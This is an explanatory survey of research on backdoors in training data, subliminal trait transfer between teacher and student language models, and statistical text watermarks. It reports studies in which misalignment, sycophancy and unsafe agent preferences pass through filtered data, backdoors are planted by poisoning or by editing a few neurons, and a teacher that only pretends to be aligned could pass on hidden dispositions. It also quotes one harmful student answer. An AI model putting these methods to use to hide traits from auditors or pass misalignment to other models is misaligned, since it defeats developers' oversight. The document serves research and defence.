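*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the data. A dataset might include 200 photographs of cats with a small yellow sticker in the corner. An attacker may have added the stickers, or an animal shelter may mark its cat photographs that way. The dataset is identical in both cases, so any detector must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one, even if it examines all the examples together.

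Text is full of harmless triggers of this kind. For example, a language model will follow "lorem ipsum" with dummy Latin, because designers' filler text appears all over the web in much the same form. A statistical test can't distinguish this pattern from a backdoor, since both consist of a rare phrase followed by a fixed and peculiar continuation.

So methods that seem to assume nothing do rely on assumptions, such as that bad examples form a small separate cluster. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different one: that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average confidence in the label that goes with a feature, on examples that have the feature, when k of the training examples have it. The feature's strength is then

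s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example adds. They estimate from many models, trained on random parts of the data, how much each example helps the model with each of the others. They then look for a group of examples that help one another unusually strongly.

This assumption fits what Souly and colleagues found. A backdoor that fails with 100 documents and works with 250 must gain a lot from the documents in between, whereas one more picture of a cat adds almost nothing to a model's ability to recognize cats. But filler text and standard legal notices are strong features too, so a developer would still have to sort the harmful features from the harmless ones. Developers also can't afford to pretrain a large language model many times, as they can with a small image classifier.

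Reference data can also restore detection. If a trusted collection of cat photographs has no stickers, stickers in a new collection are worth investigating. As with pooled tests, this works only if normal data has not changed since the trusted collection was made. This is reasonable to assume for a stable source, such as a hospital's scans from the same machine, but much less so for the web, where a new phrase is usually just the name of a new product.

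A developer can also make assumptions about harm instead of about the data. No natural feature of a dataset should lead an agent to download and run a stranger's program, so a developer who sees this happen can reject the model without knowing how it learned the behaviour. The indistinguishability argument doesn't apply here, because it concerns where a feature came from. The yellow sticker produces the same model whether it was planted or occurred naturally, and that model is faulty if the sticker makes it mistake dogs for cats. This assumption seems the most reasonable of them, and Hu and colleagues rely on it when they recommend checking an agent's commands before executing them. But it covers only harms that somebody has thought to forbid, and it would not catch a model that writes subtly flawed code. It also moves the check from the dataset to the model's behaviour, where a developer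 may not see the fault until the trigger appears.

### Datasets and models from outside

Many developers start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model someone else trained, and fine-tune it on data they may also have downloaded. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. These agents often have access to a company's files and passwords, so one successful trigger can do far more damage than a paragraph of gibberish.

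A checkpoint carries the effects of data that its new owner has never seen. Filtering the fine-tuning data does not remove the effects of bad pretraining documents. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without using training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up the network, is enough to plant one in a capable agent. Checking the datasets would not reveal these edits, but Microsoft found that leading AI agents can detect them by looking for anomalies in the model's parameters.

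## Traits carried by model-generated data

A dataset can carry unwanted behaviour even if nobody planted it. Developers often have a teacher model write training data for a student model and then filter out anything objectionable. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a student can acquire its teacher's disposition from data that never mentions that disposition. This kind of trait transfer is now usually called subliminal learning.

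### Owls in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, the teacher and the student both started as copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that comes before a conversation, telling it that it loved owls. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers and threw away every answer that was not purely numbers in a set format. They then fine-tuned the student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

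Students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the published version. The control students had also trained on lists of numbers, so the difference must come from the teacher's instruction and not from training on numbers in general.

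Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher, of the kind produced by fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, but students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers. One student told a user who had had enough of her husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep," which Live Science quoted in the title of its article.

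In a more realistic version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers and reasoning that looked aligned, but the student trained on them still became misaligned. Students trained on the same kind of reasoning from aligned teachers did not.

Nature published an extended version in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to DAIR.AI Academy's summary, *Subliminal Learning*, the additions include a replication on Google's Gemma, misalignment passed on through code, and transfer between small image classifiers with different starting parameters. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) independently confirmed the central claim but found that the strength of the effect depended on the trait, task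 and model, and that some models did not show it.

### Looking for the trait in the data

One objection is that the filters missed meaningful references to the traits. Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, raised this suspicion in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. For example, a teacher model told to love cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives.

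Cloud and colleagues searched the data for references to the traits. They asked language models to classify the data by trait, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could pick up the trait from them, and inspected many examples by hand. None of these methods reliably found the traits. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that generated the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which trait they went with.

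Failing to find meaning in the number lists doesn't prove that there is none. Testing different student models gives better evidence. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller relative of GPT-4.1, changed the preferences of students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not of students based on Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. If the numbers had contained a reference to owls that most readers of English could learn, the Qwen2.5 students should have learned it too.

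Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested the objection by adding random noise to the original model's parameters and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If learned associations such as the cat's nine lives carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. They conclude that accidental connections inside the model play a key role, although the experiment does not rule out other factors.

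As in the hiring case, no rule about single examples can separate the two datasets. A model that picks its numbers at random can write any given list whether or not it was told to love owls. The instruction only slightly changes the probability of each list, so the trait has to be in the frequencies and patterns of the whole dataset.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why imitation has side effects. Suppose that the teacher and the student both started with parameters θ₀, and that training has since moved the teacher by a small amount d, to θ₀ + d. The student now takes one small training step towards the teacher's output on some input x. Let J(x) be the table of how much each output on x changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)d. If the student's error is half the squared difference, the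 training rule changes its parameters by

s = η · J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

where η is the step size, as before. To see whether this step points in the same general direction as the teacher's move, multiply the two together:

s · d = η · ‖J(x)d‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever x is. The same holds for an average over any set of inputs, and a similar argument works for the usual error in predicting tokens. If d was one small step that reduced the teacher's error on some task, the student's step will reduce its own error on that task or leave it unchanged.

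A model with two parameters shows how this works. Let its output be a·x₁ + b·x₂. The teacher and student both start at a = 0 and b = 0, and training moves the teacher to a = 1 and b = 1. The student is then trained only on the input (1, −3), for which the teacher's output is −2. With a step size of 0.1, the student moves to a = −0.2 and b = 0.6. It now matches the teacher on that input, and the distance between its parameters and the teacher's has fallen from 1.41 to 1.26. If the input had been (1, −1), the teacher's output would have been 0, the same as the untrained student's, and the student's parameters would not have changed.

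In the first case, though, the parameter a moved the wrong way. If a preference for owls depended on a alone, imitation would have weakened that preference in the student. The theorem covers only the student's overall movement, so it does not guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. It also does not establish the size of the effect, which could be too small to matter.

The teacher and student must start from the same parameters because the effect of each parameter in a neural network depends on all the others. Two networks that started from different random parameters can behave alike and still have quite different parameters, so there is no reason to expect that training the student to match one of the teacher's outputs will make it match the others.

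The theorem also assumes a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the proof as applying only near the shared starting point. It adds that a teacher that has moved further from that point gives a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines 100 multi-step training runs of a small image classifier and attributes the transfer there to gradient alignment that persists during training. This result does not prove that the same holds for other networks.

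The theorem does not cover the main owl experiment. The teacher is made with a system prompt, so it has the same parameters as the student and d is zero. The student also trains on filtered samples of the teacher's answers, while the theorem assumes that it imitates the teacher's full output. Selecting among the answers might reverse the student's direction, which changing the inputs cannot do. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned some of their teachers, which is closer to what the theorem describes.

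*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment with handwritten digits that illustrates the theorem. A small network, the teacher, has two groups of outputs on top of the same internal layers. One group names the digit, and the other has no purpose. The researchers train only the first group, but the purposeless outputs also change because the shared layers change. A student with the same starting parameters as the teacher then learns to copy only the purposeless outputs, on images of random noise. Afterwards, it can classify handwritten digits, although it has never seen one or trained on a label.

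### Which numbers carry the trait

The theorem does not explain how lists of numbers can make a language model favour owls. Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed the earliest explanation in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. A language model computes probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens from an internal state of only a few thousand numbers, so it cannot adjust each token's probability independently. Some pairs of tokens become "entangled", so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. In Qwen2.5, "owl" and "087" are such a pair. On this account, a teacher told to love owls would write "087" slightly too often, and a student that learned to do the same would also become more likely to say "owl".

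Zur and colleagues found that, for most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in that animal's dataset than in others. They also raised Qwen2.5's preference for cats from 1% to 90% without any training, by telling it that it loved the number 23. But when they stopped the teacher from using low-probability tokens, where most entangled numbers are found, transfer of the owl preference fell only from 60% to about 28%. Either some entangled numbers are more common than expected or something else also carries the trait.

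Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that the trait still transferred when the data contained no entangled tokens. It also transferred when the teacher always wrote its most probable number, so transfer does not depend on rare numbers appearing by chance. They traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the places in a list where teachers with different favourites would have written different numbers, which make up about 5% to 18% of the tokens. Students trained only on the divergence tokens still acquired the trait, while students trained only on the other tokens acquired little or none of it.

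This is good evidence about where the signal is. It rules out entangled tokens as a complete explanation, but they can still be part of one. In experiments in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), training never scored the trait's own token, yet raising the probability of overlapping tokens was enough to install the trait. Some of the disagreement may be about words. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four meanings of a "link" between an animal and a number, including that the model tends to produce them together and that their output representations are similar. It warns that evidence for one meaning does not establish the others.

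### A direction inside the model

Even a complete list of the important numbers would not explain why a student that copies them should like owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the answer in the model's activations, the internal values it calculates as it reads. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that, when added to the activations, pushes the model's behaviour in some direction. They defined one for the teacher and one for the student:

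v(teacher) = average of [activations with the trait instruction − activations with a neutral one]

v(student) = average of [activations after fine-tuning − activations before]

During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. To test whether this caused the transfer, the researchers removed v(teacher) from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, leaving the trait instruction in place. The resulting data transmitted almost none of the trait. When they added v(teacher) to a model with no trait instruction, its data transmitted the trait. After training, undoing the change along v(student) in the student removed over half of the trait.

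On this account, the teacher's vector makes the teacher talk about owls and also shifts its choice of numbers in ways that have no meaning. Filtering removes the talk of owls but leaves the shifts in the numbers. The student can reproduce those shifts by adopting the vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. Another model represents owls differently, so reproducing the same shifts does not lead it to an owl vector.

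The account also predicts that if adding an animal's vector directly does not make a model favour that animal, number lists should not transfer the preference either. Blank and colleagues found that this held on Qwen2.5 for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. Across 16 animals, the correlation between the two effects was 0.75.

Hadley and Gultepe found evidence against part of this. Their students imitated the steering vector when one had been used to create the teacher. When the teacher had been created with a system prompt instead, the students acquired the preference at least as well but showed no similar match. The two groups used mostly different models and calculated their vectors differently. Blank and colleagues compared the teacher's activations with and without the trait instruction on number prompts, while Hadley and Gultepe derived their vectors from requests to talk about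 an animal. These differences may explain some of the conflict, but Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to learn a steering vector from a prompted teacher's data. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector does not explain the whole effect.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared several explanations on the same data. They trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favourite colours, cities, animals or trees and measured how much more likely each possible favourite became. A score based on adding the teacher's vector to the untrained student predicted these changes fairly well, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81 in 12 settings. A score based on how far the teacher favoured entangled tokens did much worse, with correlations from −0.04 to 0.29.

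They also found that students often drift towards a trait related to the teacher's. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". In 75% of cases, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's favourite. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known faults could therefore miss the larger change.

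### Small effects that add up across a dataset

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a broader explanation that does not depend on a teacher writing the data. They start from an approximation that fits many language models reasonably well:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here P(r | p, s) is the probability that the model gives response r to prompt p under system prompt s. The functions φ and ψ each turn text into a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers, and the formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Compared with an empty system prompt ∅, the instruction s moves the model in the direction v = φ(s) − φ(∅), and v · ψ(p, r) measures how much more likely the instruction makes response r.

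In lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026) assume that fine-tuning leaves ψ roughly unchanged and moves the model's default state in the direction of the sum of ψ(p, r) over all the examples. If v · ψ(p, r) is even slightly positive for most examples, the sum can point strongly along v, and the model then behaves as if it had received the instruction.

Number lists from an owl-loving teacher should meet this condition. The log of how much more likely the owl instruction made each response, averaged over the teacher's responses, is a relative entropy, which is never negative. Cachin used the same measure for hidden messages. On average, each list favours the owl instruction slightly, and training adds up the lists much as a pooled test would. This also helps explain why experiments need so many examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as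 recovering the teacher's vector from very noisy measurements, and notes that most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples.

The theory predicts that ordinary data correlates weakly with many behaviours, so selecting certain examples could be enough to teach a model one of them. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. They selected examples that an instruction such as "always respond in Spanish" would slightly favour, and excluded any directly related to the behaviour. Students trained on the selected English examples responded in Spanish. Other selections made students prefer a particular animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. A per-example filter that passes everything in the original dataset must also pass any selection from it.

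These explanations are largely compatible because they explain different things. Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, entanglement describes one way that a number and an animal can be connected, and steering vectors describe what changes inside the student. The log-linear theory predicts when small effects will accumulate. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found the first three together in Qwen2.5, where the trait was a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. Leaving divergence tokens out of training cut the shift to a quarter, within the range of chance. Entanglement predicted which letters would transfer best, and the bias corresponded to a direction in the model's later layers. Nobody has shown that the same combination occurs in every case.

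### How easily the effect disappears

Trait transfer can be fragile. Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it, as did mixing data from two different models with the same favourite. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that when an effect is this unreliable, researchers are tempted to focus on the traits that did transfer, which would make the effect look more general than it is.

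LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. Its "rank" sets how complicated the addition can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on 10,000 examples and found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks, with none when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning, and none with the simplest training rule, which uses the same step size for every parameter.

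The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, 20% with a different one and 13% with none. The original model's rate was 9%.

A reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, shows that the settings explain much of the negative result. It reports transfer at every rank and with full fine-tuning, using training steps sized for each rank and up to a million examples. The ranks that had failed needed new examples as well as more training. For them, 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists worked less well than two passes over 25,800 different ones.

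The effect is therefore not limited to LoRA, but its absence in a small trial is weak evidence that a larger dataset from the same teacher is safe. The same experiments showed that behavioural tests can be slow to detect the effect. In one run, the student almost never named cats during the first thousand training steps, although the probability it gave to "cat" rose steadily from the start.

### When the teacher and student are unrelated

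If transfer happened only between related models, a developer could avoid it by choosing a teacher from another family. Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between most of the different models they tried. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The version of the paper published in Nature therefore says that the models must be the same or "behaviourally matched" for transfer to occur.

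Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, provide further evidence that the connections are specific to individual models. They shifted models' favourite animals without a teacher, by training on uniformly random numbers and leaving selected numbers out of the training calculation. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between two runs of the same training recipe.

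Teacher and student models are often related. A company may use its current model to write training data for the next version, and thousands of developers fine-tune the same few open models. Oskar Hollinsworth, a researcher at FAR.AI who reviewed the paper for Nature, told Live Science that he thought accidental transfer was more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. Traits may also persist beyond one round of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student became the next one's teacher, and traits that reached the first student faded only slowly over the generations.

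Traits can also pass between unrelated models. Aden-Ali and colleagues found that their selected preference data affected students from different families, as the log-linear theory predicts if ψ is similar in all of them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found the same effect with data selected for misalignment or for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Both traits increased in every student, compared with training on a random selection from the same data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a related effect crossed model families and persisted despite eleven defences applied to the data.

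Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through prose than through numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a study that found this, and suggests that Cloud and colleagues saw so little transfer between models partly because they used number lists. A plausible explanation is that ordinary text can carry faint hints, such as tone or choice of detail, that any model can interpret. If so, Hickok's objection may be partly right for prose, even if it is wrong for numbers, because better filters might catch some of these hints.

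### From favourite animals to harmful behaviour

Most of the traits in these experiments are trivial. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider this a limitation and want further research on complex traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), which found transfer through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, tested only preferences for five animals. The effect was strong for two, weak for two and absent for one.

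However, how simple a trait sounds is a poor guide to whether it will transfer. A preference for frogs is as simple as a preference for cats, yet it did not transfer in Qwen2.5, while general misalignment did transfer in GPT-4.1. If Blank and colleagues are right, transfer depends on whether the model represents the trait as a single direction. Other researchers have found such a direction for emergent misalignment, so broadly bad behaviour may be simpler for the model to represent than it sounds. A plan with many steps or a detailed set of goals might not reduce to one direction, and these experiments do not show whether it could transfer.

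Some evidence suggests that traits that matter in practice can also transfer. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher agent that preferred a particular unsafe action. The researchers gave it safe tasks that did not call for the action and removed any record that contained related keywords. Students trained on the remaining records still inherited the preference. Because keyword filters are weak, this experiment rules out meaningful traces in the data less firmly than the number experiments do. A control group trained on records in the same format showed that part of the change came from distillation in general. That part disappeared once the agents could investigate before acting, but the part specific to the teacher remained.

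Traits can also depend on context, which makes them harder to notice. The student that favoured wolves did so mainly under one system prompt. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026) that backdoors passed on by trait transfer grew stronger when they added clean data, as the backdoor in the bird-name experiment had. Cloud and colleagues are most concerned about teachers that only pretend to be aligned, because such a teacher might behave well in every test and still pass on its real dispositions. This is partly why they advise developers to examine where models and data came from, as well as how the models behave.

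A teacher can also pass on a trait by scoring text that the student writes. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student write many attempts at a task and a judge model with a hidden trait score them. Training then made the student more likely to write what the judge scored highly, and the student could acquire the judge's trait. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the differences between that judge's scores and those of other judges. Because the student had written all the text, the trait could only have come from the pattern of scores.

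## What watermarks show about signals spread across text

A watermark is a statistical pattern that AI companies add to generated text so they can recognise what their models have written. It is too faint to notice in any one word. Because researchers know exactly what the pattern is, they can measure how much text it takes to detect it and whether a student model picks it up. Trait transfer is harder to study because researchers had to search the data for whatever carried the trait, and they still disagree about parts of the answer.

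### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme that a lot of later work builds on. In the version with a secret key, the model writes each token as follows.

1. A program combines the key with the previous token to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list", which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red list", which holds the rest.
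3. The program adds a fixed bonus to the model's scores for the green tokens, then picks the next token in the usual way.

The lists depend on the previous token, so a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a". The bonus mainly affects word choice where several words would fit. After "Barack", the model will almost certainly write "Obama", whether or not that word is green.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists without access to the model. A detector counts the green tokens g among the T tokens of a text and calculates

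z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the excess over chance, measured in standard deviations. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green each time and that a marked model picks green tokens 60% of the time. A text of 20 tokens will have about 12 green ones instead of 10, so z is 0.9. A fair coin does at least that well in a quarter of all trials. A text of 1,000 tokens will have about 600 instead of 500, so z is 6.3, which chance would produce less than once in a billion trials. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which gives about three false alarms in 100,000 texts. At 60% green, reaching it takes 400 tokens.

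The evidence grows with the length of the text and with the square of the bias, as in the square root law. Any single word is weak evidence, because half of all words are green by chance. A filter that judged one word at a time could remove the pattern only by rejecting every green word, which would also reject half the words in ordinary writing.

Real watermarks can make more than 60% of tokens green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a small open model to generate watermarked texts of 200 tokens, which averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Most of those it missed contained predictable text, such as near-copies of passages the model had memorised.

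Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", each repetition of the name in a human-written article adds another green token. The detector should therefore count each repeated pair only once.

### Editing and dilution

Editing weakens the signal in each word, but a longer text can make up for it. If half the words in the 60% example lost their connection to the key, the green rate would fall to 55%. At 1,000 tokens, z would drop from 6.3 to 3.2, and restoring it to 6.3 would take 4,000 tokens. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) measured this on text that people had heavily paraphrased. Their detector needed 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Detection was still possible because paraphrases tend to keep fragments of the original wording. Thorough rewriting or translation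 can weaken the signal much more, as Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledges of its own watermark.

A training dataset contains far more text than an essay, so even a very weak mark can show up. If 50.5% of the tokens in a million-token dataset are green, z is 10. The developer would then know that the dataset contains marked text, but not where.

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector can find Meta's TextSeal watermark when only a small part of a document carries it. They placed a block of 400 marked tokens in unmarked Wikipedia text. A test on the whole document stopped working once the document reached around 4,000 tokens. A detector that also searched shorter stretches still found the block in a document of 12,000 tokens, with a p-value (the probability of so strong a result by chance) below 1 in 10,000. But searching many stretches raises the threshold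 each one must meet. The search still worked when they split the 400 tokens into three pieces, but did worse with five pieces of about 80 tokens each.

### Watermarks in use today

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024 with a method called SynthID-Text. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would use a version of this method for Claude to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists text watermarks for all its recent models and several older ones. Only selected organisations, such as regulators and independent researchers, can use the detector.

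*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how SynthID-Text works. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities, and these compete in pairs. In each round, a function seeded with the watermarking key and the previous four tokens gives every candidate a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and the last candidate left becomes the next token. The detector averages the scores of all the tokens in a text, and this average is about one half for unmarked text. In the usual configuration, every token keeps its normal probability when averaged over all possible seeds. Google compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no difference.

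This restraint weakens the signal. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version on two open models from Google and Meta. A simple detector with a 1% false-alarm rate caught 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. It did barely better than chance on computer code. Code often allows only one correct next token, and at least a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The companies may use stronger settings or better detectors, but outsiders cannot check this.

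Even when the detector finds a watermark, it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A translation by Claude also carries the mark, although the ideas came from somebody else.

### Traces in a student model

A student model trained on watermarked text can learn the watermark without access to the key. The green list after a given word is always the same, so some word pairs appear slightly more often in watermarked text than in unmarked text. Training a model to predict the next token teaches it such regularities.

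Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested how strong the trace is. A watermarked Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters wrote 100,000 instructions and answers. The researchers mixed these with unmarked ones in six proportions, from 0% to 100% marked, and fine-tuned an older Llama model on each mixture. The fine-tuned models scored about the same on standard benchmarks whether or not their data was marked.

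The ordinary detector works poorly on a student's answers, because the student has learned the pattern only for word combinations that occurred in its training data. The researchers therefore fed marked text into the student and checked whether its most likely next token at each point was green, scoring 225,000 predictions. When they knew which marked texts the student might have trained on, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ even if only 1% of the training data was marked. When they had to use other text from the same teacher, it was below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked. When they could see only the student's answers and did not know its training data, they needed about 10% marked to reach the same level.

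These tests can give very misleading results if they count repeated tokens, because an innocent student, meaning one that never trained on marked data, may copy a green word from the marked text in its context. In one version of the test, innocent models had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ without a correction for this and 0.42 with it, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should give. The 2025 paper *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* describes another bias, in which an innocent model can choose green tokens too often because its language resembles the teacher's. As with other pooled tests, it helps to compare the result with that of a model known to be innocent.

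Later studies have found similar traces in other settings. In the *TextSeal* experiments, a teacher model with 14 billion parameters wrote out solutions to maths problems, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They then fine-tuned a student model with 3 billion parameters on about 2,000 of the solutions. Checking every answer for correctness did not stop the watermarks from carrying over. All three that they tried, including SynthID-Text, left clear traces in the student, and for TextSeal the p-value was about 10⁻¹¹⁰. *BitMark* (2025) reports the same effect with images. After a second image generator was fine-tuned on marked images, a detector recognised 99.7% of its output at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

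Some students inherit only part of the pattern, and *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) derives the best tests for both full and partial inheritance.

How well a student learns a watermark depends on how often the same situation recurs. The key can be combined with the previous token alone or with several previous tokens, known as the window. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 different windows of one token, 2.5 billion of two, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ of four. With longer windows, the student sees each green list less often and has less chance to learn it. Sander and colleagues compared three window lengths, using training data that was entirely marked:

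| Window, in tokens | Average p-value for 100 tokens of the training text, with the key | Average p-value for the student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁸·⁶ | 10⁻⁴³·⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶·⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰·² |
| 4 | 10⁻⁶·⁷ | 10⁻¹·⁴ |

Anyone with the key could easily detect all three watermarks in the training text, but the student learned the first thoroughly and hardly learned the last. A signal can therefore be obvious to someone who knows what to look for and still have little effect on a model trained on it.

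### Watermarks that nobody can find without the key

An observer without the key could eventually discover the green-list scheme's pattern by counting which words follow which. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) showed in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* how to prevent this with a pseudorandom function. Such a function uses a secret key to compute results that no efficient program can distinguish from random numbers without the key.

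The model starts each response with ordinary random choices. Once the text contains enough randomness, it becomes the seed for the pseudorandom function, whose output replaces the random numbers the model would have used to choose later tokens. Someone with the key can recompute those numbers and check whether the tokens agree with them. To everyone else the numbers are effectively random, and because each response has a new seed, there is no fixed list to discover by counting.

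The guarantee covers every efficient test A that does not have the key, including one that sends the model as many prompts as it can and chooses each in the light of earlier answers:

|P(A outputs 1 with the marked model) − P(A outputs 1 with the ordinary model)| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is a security parameter that sets the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of λ. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography relies on this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

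The evidence is still in the text, and an auditor with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every key until one fitted. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, and testing them all at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. The pooled tests described earlier fail when a dataset contains too little evidence. Here the dataset can contain plenty of evidence, but finding it takes too much computation, so collecting more examples does not help.

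Auditors who do not know what pattern to look for therefore cannot show, by any feasible examination, that a dataset contains no hidden pattern or that none of it came from a particular model. Paraphrasing the data first would not necessarily remove a hidden pattern, because Golowich and Moitra (2024) study undetectable watermarks that survive changes to a constant fraction of the text.

The watermarks in common use are weaker than this. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) notes that several well-known schemes, including the green list, are detectable without the key in principle, but detecting them can still be hard in practice. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. None of the first ten versions of the test detected a watermark. Experiments on an open model showed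 that a small difference in how a company implements the watermark can hide it from the test while leaving it active, which is one possible reason for the result.

A redesigned test, which measured how much a model's choice of a word depended on the digits just before it, did find a difference. The frequency of Fable's most common word varied by 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were not yet watermarked. After Anthropic began watermarking those two, one rose from 12 points to 47, while the other still showed no clear effect. But an open model with no watermark varied by 59 points on the same kind of prompt. Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's result, but the planned analysis was inconclusive because Fable had refused some kinds of prompt more often than others. An auditor without the key can therefore miss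 a real watermark or mistake a model's ordinary word patterns for one.

### Can a model learn what no test can find?

The limit also applies to training, as it does for signals too faint to detect. If students trained on a model's marked data misbehaved noticeably more often than students trained on its unmarked data, a developer could efficiently detect the watermark without the key by training a student and testing it. The guarantee of undetectability rules this out, so the watermark can make almost no difference to any behaviour the developer can test.

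The key holder, unlike the developer, can check whether the student's own writing carries the mark. A student that has memorised marked passages may repeat them, and the key holder would recognise those. But to mark new text, the student would have to predict the function's output for seeds it has never seen, which is infeasible because the function is pseudorandom.

Experiments with ordinary watermarks are consistent with this. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that student models can learn to write strongly watermarked text, but that they need many more examples when the watermark distorts the teacher's writing less. The results for different window lengths also suggest that patterns tend to be harder to learn when they are harder to notice without the key, though these studies compared only a few schemes.

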